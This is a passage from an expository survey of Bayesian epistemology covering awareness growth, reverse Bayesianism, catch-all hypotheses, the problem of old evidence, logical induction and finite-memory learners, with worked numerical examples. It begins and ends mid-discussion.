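If she later learns that Jan isn't a leftist and conditionalizes, she returns to her original credences. Richard Bradley (not Darren Bradley, who wrote about forgetting and Sleeping Beauty) defended a closely related rule in 2017. He argued that a believer who merely discovers that her list of options was incomplete has no reason to change how she compares the options already on it.

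Adding "leftist" to the list is an expansion, because the new option excludes all the old ones. A refinement splits an old option. The woman might discover that liberals include both classical liberals and ordoliberals, who belong to a German school that wants the state to keep markets competitive. Liberal, centrist and conservative still cover everything she considers possible, so if the ratios of her credences in them stay the same, the credences must too. She only has to divide the 0.2 she gave "liberal" between the two kinds.

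The rule doesn't require her to give "leftist" 0.2. If she gave it 0.6, her other credences would become 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, and their ratios would still be preserved. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) treats this as a key limitation of Karni and Vierø's model. The paper adds an assumption that makes it possible to calculate the other probabilities, but only if the person already has probabilities for the new events. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the model to cover discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

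### Ideas that bear on old questions

The rule is less plausible when the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she told him she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He now has good reason to lower his credence in an affair relative to his credence in a warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson also point to nineteenth-century physicists who wondered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's presentation of special relativity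 changed how likely they thought each answer was.

Both examples may involve more than a new idea. The physicists came to accept Einstein's theory as well as understand it, and the man's friend may know something about a party. A third example, which avoids this difficulty, involves a woman going to a cinema that will show one film. She expects it to be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

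To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose she began with 0.5 for each genre. She now gives easy language 0.8, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given hard language. Her credence in a thriller becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The ratio of thriller to comedy was 1 to 1 and is now 0.62 to 0.38, although nobody has told her anything about the film. This case is a refinement, so limiting it to refinements wouldn't fix the rule.

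A defender could reply that she was reasoning badly before, because she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but not all of it until she thought about the difficulty of the language. A defender could also divide the change into two steps, where she first adds the new possibilities, keeping the old ratios, and then revises her credences. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to prompt the second step. Even if we accept both steps, reverse Bayesianism governs only the first, so it constrains little about what her final credences should be.

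Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two old options should stay the same when the new possibilities are irrelevant to comparing them. They also consider a weaker rule, called Awareness Rigidity, which requires only that her new credences, given that one of the old possibilities is true, match her old credences. For example, if the cinema-goer realized that the film could be a drama and thought that most dramas there were French, her overall credence in "French" could rise, so long as her credence in "French" given that the film is a thriller or a comedy stayed the same. But after a refinement the old possibilities still cover everything, so this rule too forbids her to move from 0.5 to 0.62. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansions.

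### A singer in the shower

We would still need a way to tell which comparisons a new possibility leaves unchanged. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) uses two cases with the same structure to show how hard it is to find one.

A guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and has credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then she realizes that there might be another tenant.

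Under reverse Bayesianism, the guest's credences in "landlord" and "tenant" must stay equal, and since these cover all the possibilities she is considering, each stays at 0.5. Her credences in "landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so "Bob" stays at 0.5 too. She must therefore give the new possibility, the other tenant, a credence of 0.

An earlier draft by Steele and Stefánsson restricted the rule in a way that avoids this result. One way for two old options to qualify was for both to be incompatible with the new possibility. "Landlord" and "Bob" are both incompatible with "another tenant", so their probabilities must stay equal. "Tenant" is compatible with it, so its ratio to "landlord" may change. The guest can therefore move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for another tenant, which seems sensible.

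In Mahtani's other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. She thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so she also gives 0.5 to the coin landing lion-side up. Then she becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. "Heads" and "lion" are both incompatible with "Stonehenge", so the restricted rule requires their probabilities to stay equal. If she gives Stonehenge 0.1, she must give heads and lion 0.45 each, which makes tails 0.55. But learning that the tails side comes in two designs gives her no reason to think a fair coin favours tails.

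| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Another tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | no credence |
| A sensible response in the flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A sensible response to the coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The old credences and the logical relations between the options are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these can't give different results. Mahtani thinks the difference comes from the believer's existing attitudes to possibilities she hadn't consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals he is another tenant. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised. A guest who was close friends with Bob and the landlord, and had often stayed in their small flat, would be astonished. Neither guest had thought of another tenant, so something else about their states of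 mind must explain the difference.

If we count these attitudes as credences, the guest had a credence in "another tenant" all along. Conditionalization can then explain her response when evidence, such as the tone of the singing, brings the possibility to mind. It can't explain a change in her credences when the thought simply occurs to her. Mahtani also doesn't claim that people have such attitudes to radically new concepts. It is harder to believe that physicists in 1850 had a credence in special relativity than that the guest was disposed to be surprised by another tenant.

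Pettigrew has a counterexample that involves only Jan's politics. Suppose the woman's credences that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative are 1/3 each, because she has no information favouring any of them. She then finds out about ordoliberals, and still has no information favouring any position. She might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four, as she would have done if she had known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is some kind of liberal is then 1/2, twice her credence that Jan is a conservative, although the two used to be equal. One can object that ordoliberals are a kind of liberal and shouldn't count as a separate option. Pettigrew answers that the level at which people classify a political position is no evidence of how common it is. His answer works against someone who insists on equal credences for liberals and conservatives. It also means that the woman's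 credences depend on which subdivisions she happens to have heard of, and they would change again if she learned to distinguish two kinds of conservative.

### Revising the list before the credences

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases show that a step is missing. Before the guest can keep the ratios between her old options, she has to decide which items on her new list correspond to items on the old one. Roussos calls this step awareness revision. She extends her credences to the new items only afterwards. He recommends that she preserve as much as she can of her earlier reasoning about how the possibilities are structured.

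In the flat example, this might mean that she treats the landlord and Bob as her original options, since she was thinking about which person was singing, and works out her credence in "tenant" afterwards. With the coin, she was thinking about two sides, so she would keep heads and tails equal and divide the credence in tails between the designs. The believer's earlier reasoning thus determines how to assign the credences, which no formal restriction could do. Roussos calls the proposal partial, and it is less clear how it would help in the cinema example, where the woman easily recognizes "thriller" and "comedy" on her new list.

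*Second order awareness update*, a more recent economics paper, applies reverse Bayesianism to someone who is unsure which credences to have. She updates each candidate set of credences by the ratio rule and has a second-order belief about which of the results to adopt. The ratio between her average credences can then change, even though the ratio within each candidate stays the same. Suppose she is divided equally between two candidates, one with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B, and the other with the reverse. If the first gives a new option 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, her average credences go from 0.5 each to 0.30 in A and 0.40 in B.

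Romanovskiy also thinks that the rule has exceptions, but argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences. On this view, a believer can revise credences systematically even without a rule that holds in every case.

### "Something else"

The woman could have avoided the problem by reserving some credence from the start for options she hadn't thought of. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if and only if none of their listed hypotheses is true. She could have given 0.16 to liberal, 0.24 to centrist, 0.40 to conservative and 0.20 to "something else". When she thought of leftists, she could then have divided the 0.20, perhaps into 0.15 for leftist and 0.05 for whatever she still hadn't thought of, without changing her other credences.

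Many philosophers think that catch-alls are defective, because nobody can say how probable they are or how probable they make the evidence. Suppose the woman hears that Jan has joined a picket line. To conditionalize on this, she needs its likelihood under each hypothesis, meaning how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true. She might say 0.4 for a liberal, 0.2 for a centrist and 0.1 for a conservative. But what is its likelihood if Jan is something else? If that means a leftist, 0.8 may be about right, and her credence in "something else" rises to

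(0.20 × 0.8) / (0.16 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.8) = 0.51

If "something else" means a monarchist, the likelihood may be only 0.05, and her credence in "something else" falls to 0.06. Her credence in "liberal" would be 0.21 in the first calculation and 0.40 in the second, so the uncertainty about the catch-all affects every other credence. Only the ratios between the listed options are the same in both calculations, at 8 to 6 to 5.

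For this reason Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 that scientists should give the catch-all an indefinite credence, or none, and compare only the theories they have formulated. Romanovskiy prefers their proposal to others that include a catch-all, but denies that a believer must always include one. Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic doubt about whether anyone can understand "none of the above", since that would seem to require a grasp of all the possibilities, including those she can't describe. They admit this objection may prove too much, since people have credences in all sorts of claims they can't spell out precisely.

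### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that catch-all hypotheses are no worse than others, and that orthodox Bayesianism can use them to represent awareness growth. In her example, a person with a wrapped book has considered that it might be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories.

A person who knows that the giver loves experimental literature has good reason to expect neither a novel nor poems, though she can't say what else the gift might be. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have later abandoned may be confident that the right theory is one that nobody has thought of yet. Listed hypotheses can also be very hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics may hear of two candidate theories and understand them no better than "some other theory". De Canson concludes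 that difficulty in assigning probabilities is a matter of degree and isn't special to catch-alls.

This answers the charge that we can never say anything about the catch-all's probability. It works less well for evidence such as the picket line, whose likelihood depends on what the missing option is. But de Canson could point out that "conservative" also covers people who would behave very differently on a picket line, so the woman already had to average over different kinds of conservative to assign it a likelihood of 0.1. Unlike with the catch-all, though, she can name some of those kinds.

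De Canson also argues that catch-alls are more than a device to make room for future ideas. The probability axioms apply to a set of propositions that includes the negation of each of its members, so anyone with a credence in "it is a novel or a collection of poems" should also have one in "it is neither". Formally, "it is neither" is a negation like "it will not rain", which nobody considers defective. When the person learns about short stories, she divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as she might divide poems into prose poems and verse. De Canson therefore treats every expansion as a refinement, and describes awareness growth as an increase in the believer's ability to tell possibilities apart.

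Her proposal avoids a problem with leaving out the catch-all. If the only possibilities are those the woman can describe, the axioms require her to be certain that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and to bet any amount on it. But the proposal works only if the woman already gives "something else" a credence above 0. If her credences in the three options add up to 1, "something else" has no credence to divide, so "leftist" gets 0 too.

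De Canson accepts that some people may be convinced that their list of options is complete. She says they mistake a claim that could be false for a necessary truth. In her view, they therefore fail the Bayesian requirement of logical omniscience, and awareness growth adds no new problem. This seems right as a defence of the orthodox theory, but it is little help to someone who has made the mistake and now has to decide what to think about Jan.

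Even for a cautious believer, refinement describes the change without determining the new credences. De Canson's account does not require the woman to divide 0.20 into 0.15 and 0.05, or forbid the cinema-goer from changing her credence in a thriller. De Canson separates how to represent awareness growth from how a believer should respond to it, and answers only the first question. She also leaves aside whether evidence someone already had can support a theory they think of later.

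### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalization and asks what response each supports when a believer's awareness grows. Three are about practical decisions and three about accuracy, and all six support conditionalization when someone learns new evidence.

One pair of arguments, the accuracy argument by Greaves and Wallace and an older argument by Peter Brown about making good decisions, compares plans by the value the believer expects from them. The football fan could calculate the expected error of her plan because she knew she would learn whether her team had won or lost. Jan's friend can't list the new ideas she might have, because listing them would mean having them already. Pettigrew suggests that we can treat her plan as a disposition she isn't aware of. But the possibilities to which she assigns credences still don't specify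 which new ideas she will have in each, so there is no expected value to calculate. The arguments therefore place no limit on how she responds.

Two other arguments, Lewis's betting argument and an accuracy argument by Briggs and Pettigrew, apply to the believer's credences and her plan together. On these arguments, her present credences must be some weighted average of the credences she might have after her awareness grows, a requirement that resembles the reflection principle. Pettigrew considers it too weak. Suppose her credence is 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. She is disposed to raise "right" to 7/12 if she learns to distinguish two kinds of leftist, and "left" to 7/12 if she learns to distinguish two kinds of rightist. Both responses seem arbitrary, but the resulting credences average 1/2, so they meet the requirement.

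Stefánsson thinks there are hardly any general limits on how people respond to awareness growth when it happens. But in a talk at the *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, he argued that there are surprisingly strict limits on how they can expect to respond to growth they anticipate. The two views are compatible. A woman who expects to think of new options, without knowing what they are, can already ask how doing so will change her credences.

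The last two arguments, Gallow's accuracy argument and its practical counterpart, don't involve plans. In Gallow's argument, a believer who has learned E uses her old credences to work out which new ones have the highest expected accuracy, ignoring possibilities in which E is false. If an old option merely splits, she has learned nothing that rules out a possibility, so she should keep her old credences. This would forbid the move from 1/3 to 1/2 in "liberal" that Pettigrew considers reasonable. After an expansion, her old credences don't cover every possibility, so she can't use them to calculate expected accuracy, and the arguments again don't restrict her new credences.

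According to Pettigrew, Gallow's argument holds only while the believer still accepts her old credences as a guide. If the evidence permits several sets of credences, her own set is special to her only because she sees the world through it. Thinking of a new possibility can make her stop doing so. For example, she may realize that she would have started with different credences if she had known about leftists, or that her old credences would lead her to accept a foolish set of bets. With credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, she would pay £0.20, £0.30 and £0.50 for £1 tickets on liberal, centrist and conservative. She would get her £1 back if one of the three is right and lose it all if Jan is a leftist, so she could not make a profit.

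The loss of confidence is usually local. Thinking of leftists may upset her credences about Jan's politics, but it shouldn't affect her credence about how many white rhinos are left in the wild. New evidence can upset old credences too, but Pettigrew thinks this happens less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. He concludes that rationality constrains how people respond to new possibilities much less often than how they respond to new evidence.

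On Pettigrew's view, someone may also abandon her credences without any new evidence or idea. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon, though she has learned nothing in between. Her squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If her credence had been 0.5 both times, they would have added up to 0.50, so she was certain to be less accurate than she could have been. Pettigrew replies that by the afternoon she can no longer change her morning credence, and that moving from 0.4 to 0.6 makes her more accurate if it rains.

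The reply is correct about Jan's options in the afternoon, but it also excuses Fickle Frank. Someone who thinks Frank is irrational could still accept much of what Pettigrew says about Jan by treating her realization that she would have started with different credences as a reason to change the ones she has. Pettigrew uses that realization only to describe when people tend to abandon their old credences.

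## A new theory that explains an old observation

Jan's friend thought of a new possibility without any evidence that called for it. Scientists often think of a theory that explains something they have known for years.

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. In the mid-nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier calculated that Newton's theory left a small part of it unexplained, now put at about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) a century. Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in 1915, and other physicists found the argument very persuasive. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that conditionalization can't explain why they found it so persuasive.

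Let T be general relativity and E the unexplained advance of the perihelion. When astronomers learned E, nobody had a credence in T, so they had nothing to update. When Einstein proposed T, physicists were already certain of E, and conditionalizing on it again changes nothing:

Cr(T | E) = Cr(T and E) / Cr(E) = Cr(T) / 1 = Cr(T)

The physicist who raised her credence in general relativity from 0.1 to 0.5 after the eclipse of 1919 could not have raised it by conditionalizing on Mercury's orbit, because she was already certain of the astronomers' figures. If she had been 99% sure of them, her credence would have risen only from 0.1 to 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101. Glymour gives other examples of new theories supported by old evidence. Copernicus relied on observations astronomers had made over many centuries, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws Kepler had already established.

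Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions. The first is the historical question of why Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he did the calculation. The second is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for the theory, now that thinking about it no longer makes any physicist more confident. The replies to Glymour look better or worse depending on which question they are meant to answer.

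### Setting the evidence aside

Someone who tosses a coin three times and gets two heads judges whether the coin is fair by using the credence she had in that result before the tosses, not her present credence of 1. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach recommended something similar for old evidence in their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*. The physicist should ask what her credences would be if she didn't know about Mercury.

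Suppose that without this knowledge she would give general relativity 0.1 and Newton's theory 0.9, and that Newton's theory gives the observed advance a probability of only 0.001. (These numbers are only for illustration.) General relativity entails the advance, so her credence in it would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.1009. Her credence in general relativity given the advance would be

0.1 / 0.1009 = 0.99

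Glymour doubted that physicists have the credences this calculation needs. Belief in the advance built up over decades, whereas a coin toss happens at a definite moment. Simon Newcomb recalculated the advance around 1890 and got a substantially higher figure than Le Verrier. Both men had cut short an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle removed that doubt in 1912 by getting nearly the same figure as Newcomb with a different method. It isn't clear which of these moments a physicist should imagine returning to. If she has to work out what she would have believed in 1850, she also needs to know a lot of history, and Glymour thought it absurd to criticize scientists' judgements because they hadn't studied it.

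Howson himself gave up the reply in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017). Some evidence is too entangled with a person's other beliefs to remove cleanly. More importantly, if credences are meant to measure what she actually believes, she can't have a credence of 0.1009 in something she is certain of.

Howson kept the calculation but changed how he interpreted the probabilities. On the objective Bayesian view he came to prefer, a probability measures how far a body of information supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. So we can ask how far the rest of physics supported general relativity in 1915, and how much support Mercury adds. Astronomers put the advance at 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5, so Einstein's prediction of 43 fitted well and Newton's theory fitted very badly. He thinks we don't need an exact starting probability, because any that isn't tiny leads to a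 high final one.

This is close to conditionalizing an ur-prior on everything physicists knew, and it gives a good answer to the question about Mercury's standing as evidence today. It does less well with Einstein in 1915. General relativity entailed the advance before he had worked that out, so the objective probability in our example was already 0.99. That is the credence he should end up with, but it doesn't represent the discovery that took him there. Pregel (2023) raises a similar problem for Jan Sprenger's proposal, which also removes the old evidence. Scientists already knew the evidence when they had their insight, so we can't explain the insight's effect on them by imagining that they didn't know it.

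### Learning what a theory implies

Garber's own reply is that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that his theory entails the advance. He could conditionalize on that.

Standard Bayesianism rules this out because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. Garber considered this requirement absurd even apart from the Mercury case. It makes a person irrational if she doesn't know the smallest prime above a million, but not if she doesn't know how many books the Library of Congress has.

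Garber's remedy is to limit the believer's credences to the sentences that matter to her problem, rather than have them cover everything anyone could say. He compares the Bayesian method to a pocket calculator into which a scientist enters only those sentences. One of them can be "T entails E", which the calculator treats as a single unit with no internal structure, so the probability axioms allow it any credence from 0 to 1. To make the sentence behave like a claim about entailment, Garber adds the condition that anyone certain of both T and "T entails E" must be certain of E.

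He gives an example in which the believer is certain of E throughout:

| | T is true | T is false |
|---|---|---|
| T entails E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T doesn't entail E | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in T is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. When she learns that T entails E, she conditionalizes on this logical fact in the ordinary way. She rules out the bottom row, and her credence in T rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The example shows that such a discovery can raise her credence, but not that it should. If we swap the two numbers in the top row and change both numbers in the bottom row to 0.3, her credence in T still starts at 0.4, but it falls to 0.25 when she learns of the entailment. Garber's conditions allow this. John Earman later found further conditions that guarantee a rise, and Sprenger, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson extended the approach to theories that explain the evidence without strictly entailing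 it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these more general versions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

Howson mainly objects that Garber has picked the wrong evidence. Physicists, including Einstein, say that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity. In Garber's account, a fact of pure logic confirmed it, which Howson finds bizarre. He accepts that discovering this fact raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could also have done that without being evidence for the theory.

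The comparison with a drug seems unfair, since working out what a theory implies is a good reason to change one's mind about it. But Howson is right that the entailment matters only because Mercury moves as the theory predicts. If physicists had been certain that Mercury's perihelion didn't advance by 43 arcseconds a century, learning that general relativity entails that advance would have refuted the theory. So it seems best to use Garber's account for the change in Einstein's credence and Howson's for the support that Mercury gives the theory. Glymour himself thought the entailment reply was partly right, because someone has to discover the connection between theory and evidence that matters. But he denied that this connection is simply entailment, and he thought credences were the least interesting part of the story.

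### Using the evidence again

Garber's reply assumes a believer who already has a credence in T, so it doesn't explain where that credence came from. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) start with this problem in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. Their approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, relies on a catch-all hypothesis.

In their example, a food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the restaurant takes them and 20% if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began with a credence of 1/2 in each, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives would be very surprising even from a careless kitchen,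 and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive.

She could give this new hypothesis a credence of 0.01 on the spot and scale the others down, as reverse Bayesianism allows. She would then still be 99% sure that the kitchen is careless, which seems wrong, because the five positives are the best reason to suspect the strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn have her go back to the beginning instead. She decides what credence the new hypothesis should have had before the tests, takes it out of the catch-all, and conditionalizes all three hypotheses on the five results. If the new hypothesis gets 0.01 at this earlier stage, the result is very different:

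| | Careful kitchen | Careless kitchen | Contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence after the tests, with two hypotheses | almost 0 | almost 1 | no credence |
| Rebuilt starting credence | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Probability of five positives | 0.0000000001 | 0.00032 | 1 |
| Credence after using the results again | almost 0 | 0.016 | 0.984 |

Wenmackers and Romeijn give the three hypotheses equal starting credences, which makes contamination 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. In either case, the tests still determine the ratio between the probabilities of the two original hypotheses.

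Since the catch-all has no definite credence, these credences are conditional on one of the three hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation to leave room for new theories.

Howson replies that this is the counterfactual approach again, because the inspector knows the results but calculates as if she didn't. That seems right, but the problem is less serious here than with Mercury, because she can remember what she thought about test strips before lunch or look up how often they are faulty.

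A bigger worry is that she may invent a hypothesis to fit whatever has happened. Howson describes someone who tosses a coin 100 times and then proposes that the coin was bound to land heads exactly as often as it did and that most of the moon is green cheese. This hypothesis makes the observed number of heads certain, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair doesn't, so only a very low starting credence can keep the invented hypothesis from ending up more credible. But nobody had a credence in it before the tosses, and someone who has to choose one now already knows what final credence each choice will lead to.

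Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that the inspector's method loses a long-run guarantee. A believer who conditionalizes and gives the true hypothesis some credence from the start will, with probability 1, eventually predict as well as that hypothesis does. Open-minded Bayesians who use the inspector's method might instead keep thinking of false hypotheses that fit all the past results, and the old evidence would put each one ahead of the truth. A version of the guarantee returns if they treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past results exactly as well as they did, so that it competes only on future evidence. But the inspector's five positives would then no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, and she would have to test another dish.

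### A market in mathematical claims

Garber allowed a believer to be unsure of a logical truth, but he said very little about how unsure she should be. For example, someone who knows only that about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime might start with a probability of 0.07 that 1,000,003 is prime. She might raise it to 0.27 after finding that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, because about 27% of the numbers near a million that pass this test are prime. With enough division she can prove that it is prime and move to 1. Each step looks reasonable, though she has only been thinking about mathematical facts that were already settled.

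Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed a general theory of such credences at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarizes the theory. The full version, *Logical Induction* (2016), describes a program that gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these credences day by day while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

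As in the betting arguments, a credence is a price. A share in "1,000,003 is prime" is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the program will buy or sell shares at its current price. The traders are computer programs too. Each day a trader submits an order that depends on the prices so far, and it must compute that order in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

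Most sentences have no proof yet, so the theory values a trader's shares under every way of marking sentences true or false that respects words like "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. Until someone proves that 1,000,003 is prime, some of these assignments make it prime and others don't. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, then according to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), prices would measure whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. A trader beats the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The program is a logical inductor if no quick trader can beat it.

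*Logical Induction* constructs such a program in three steps:

1. The program goes through a list of all the quick traders and lets one more join each day. It can't let them all in at once, because the list is infinite.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. The budgets shrink along the list so that their total is finite. It then adds all the orders together, as if they came from a single large trader.
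3. It looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. For example, if the trader would buy shares in a sentence below $0.30 and sell them above $0.30, the program sets the price at $0.30, and no trade takes place.

Such prices always exist, provided that a small change in prices produces only a small change in each order. The program finds prices close enough to these to limit the large trader's gain to $0.50 on the first day, $0.25 on the second, and so on, for a total of at most $1. If one of the small traders could make unlimited gains, the large trader would too, because the budgets limit how much the others can lose. The $1 limit rules this out, so no quick trader can beat the market.

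### Guarantees in the long run

Suppose the program priced a sentence at $0.50 and its negation at $0.40 every day. A trader could make a Dutch book against it by buying one share of each for a total of $0.90, since together they are worth $1. The trader would gain $0.10 a day without risk, and its gains would have no limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake forever. It can still make it every day for a year, because a trader that gains $36.50 and then nothing more hasn't beaten the market. This criterion is therefore weaker than the usual Dutch book standard, which rules out any sure loss and not just losses that a quick trader could keep inflicting forever.

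Most of the guarantees are therefore about the long run. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. If the theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If a quick program can list sentences that are all provable, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 1 as it goes down the list, often long before it could prove them one by one. If the truth values in a list look random to every quick trader but 10% of the sentences are true, the prices approach 0.10. This is like using the frequency of primes to estimate the chance that a number is prime before doing the division. None of these results gives a date by which the price of a particular sentence will be accurate.

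The method is also far too slow to use. In the third step, the program searches through possible lists of prices, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of sentences. With 100 possible prices for each of ten sentences, there are 10²⁰ lists. The program needs much more computing power than any of the traders it protects itself against. *Logical Induction* therefore shows that a believer with finite computing power can meet the standard, but not that a person or a practical machine could.

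Conditionalization has a smaller role in this theory than in standard Bayesianism. When the program learns a new theorem, it computes new prices the same way it does on any other day, and they needn't match yesterday's conditional prices. This is reasonable because yesterday's conditional prices also came from limited computation, and another day's calculation may improve them. Someone whose credence in "1,000,003 is prime" was 0.07, conditional on some other theorem, shouldn't have to adopt 0.07 on learning that theorem if they have since noticed that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 1,000,003. But conditionalizing is still allowed, since if we add a new axiom and condition all of a logical inductor's prices on it, the resulting prices also meet the criterion. A form of the reflection principle still holds too, because in the long run a logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices.

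A logical inductor could be unsure whether general relativity entails the advance of Mercury's perihelion, then become sure by calculating. But it couldn't acquire the theory's concepts the way physicists did in 1915, because someone has to choose its language before trading begins.

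## A machine with five memory states

A logical inductor needs an enormous amount of memory and computing time. In 1970, Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover published a result about the opposite extreme, a learner with hardly any memory.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two biases are initially equally likely. A device registers the tosses one at a time and keeps guessing which bias the coin has. The device is always in one of m states, and its state is its only memory of earlier tosses. After each toss, it moves to another state or stays in the same one, following a fixed rule that depends only on its current state and the latest toss. The rule may be partly random.

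A Bayesian with unlimited memory would find this easy. Each head multiplies her odds on the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. She only has to remember how many more heads than tails there have been, and her chance of guessing wrong tends to zero. But that number can grow without limit, so no fixed set of states can record it. Hellman and Cover proved that the device's long-run error can't be lower than

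1 / (1 + 1.5^(m − 1))

The error probability is 0.40 with two states, which is no better than guessing from the last toss alone. It drops to about 0.165 with five states, and 13 states are needed to bring it below 0.01.

### Staying put at the ends

The obvious five-state device is a counter. It moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, unless it is already at the last state in that direction. It guesses "60%" in states 4 and 5, "40%" in states 1 and 2, and at random in state 3. It keeps the same count as a Bayesian, except that its count can't go beyond two in either direction.

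Hellman and Cover's near-optimal device moves like the plain counter in the middle states, but when a toss goes against an end state, it leaves that state with only a tiny probability. The table shows the share of time spent in each state with the 60% coin, both for the plain counter and for a device that leaves an end state on only one in 100 such tosses.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Error |
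|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps | 7.6% | 11.4% | 17.1% | 25.6% | 38.4% | 0.275 |
| Leaves an end 1 time in 100 | 16.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 82.5% | 0.167 |

Making the probability of leaving smaller still brings the error as close to 0.165 as we like.

The second device does better because it rarely crosses from the correct end to the wrong one. With the 60% coin, a device in state 1, the wrong end, leaves it on 0.6% of tosses and then has a 42% chance of reaching state 5, the correct end, before falling back. A device in state 5 leaves it on 0.4% of tosses and then has only a 12% chance of reaching state 1 before returning. The device therefore moves from the wrong end to the correct end about once in 400 tosses, and from the correct end to the wrong end about once in 2,000.

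The best device disregards nearly all contrary evidence once it has reached an end state. Someone who finds either device in state 5 after a long run should be about 84% confident that the coin is the one that lands heads 60% of the time. If she finds it in state 4, she should be about 69% confident. If a tail comes up in state 5, conditionalization lowers the 84% to 77%. Neither device has a state for 77%, so it must either stay in state 5, at 84%, or drop to state 4, at 69%. The plain counter always drops, so it spends more than half its time in the three middle states, which carry less information about the coin.

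The device has to leave at random because counting the tails it has disregarded would take more states than it has. Randomizing seldom helps someone who is deciding alone. As Topey notes in *Best Laid Plans*, J. R. Isbell proved in 1957 that it helps such a person only when she may face what looks like the same decision again without remembering whether she has faced it before.

The device takes a long time to reach its low error rate. Starting from state 3, it soon reaches an end state, but with the 60% coin it reaches the wrong one first 31% of the time, and it may then take hundreds of tosses to leave. If someone could swap the coin halfway through, a device this slow to leave an end state would be a poor design.

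### Biases from a small memory

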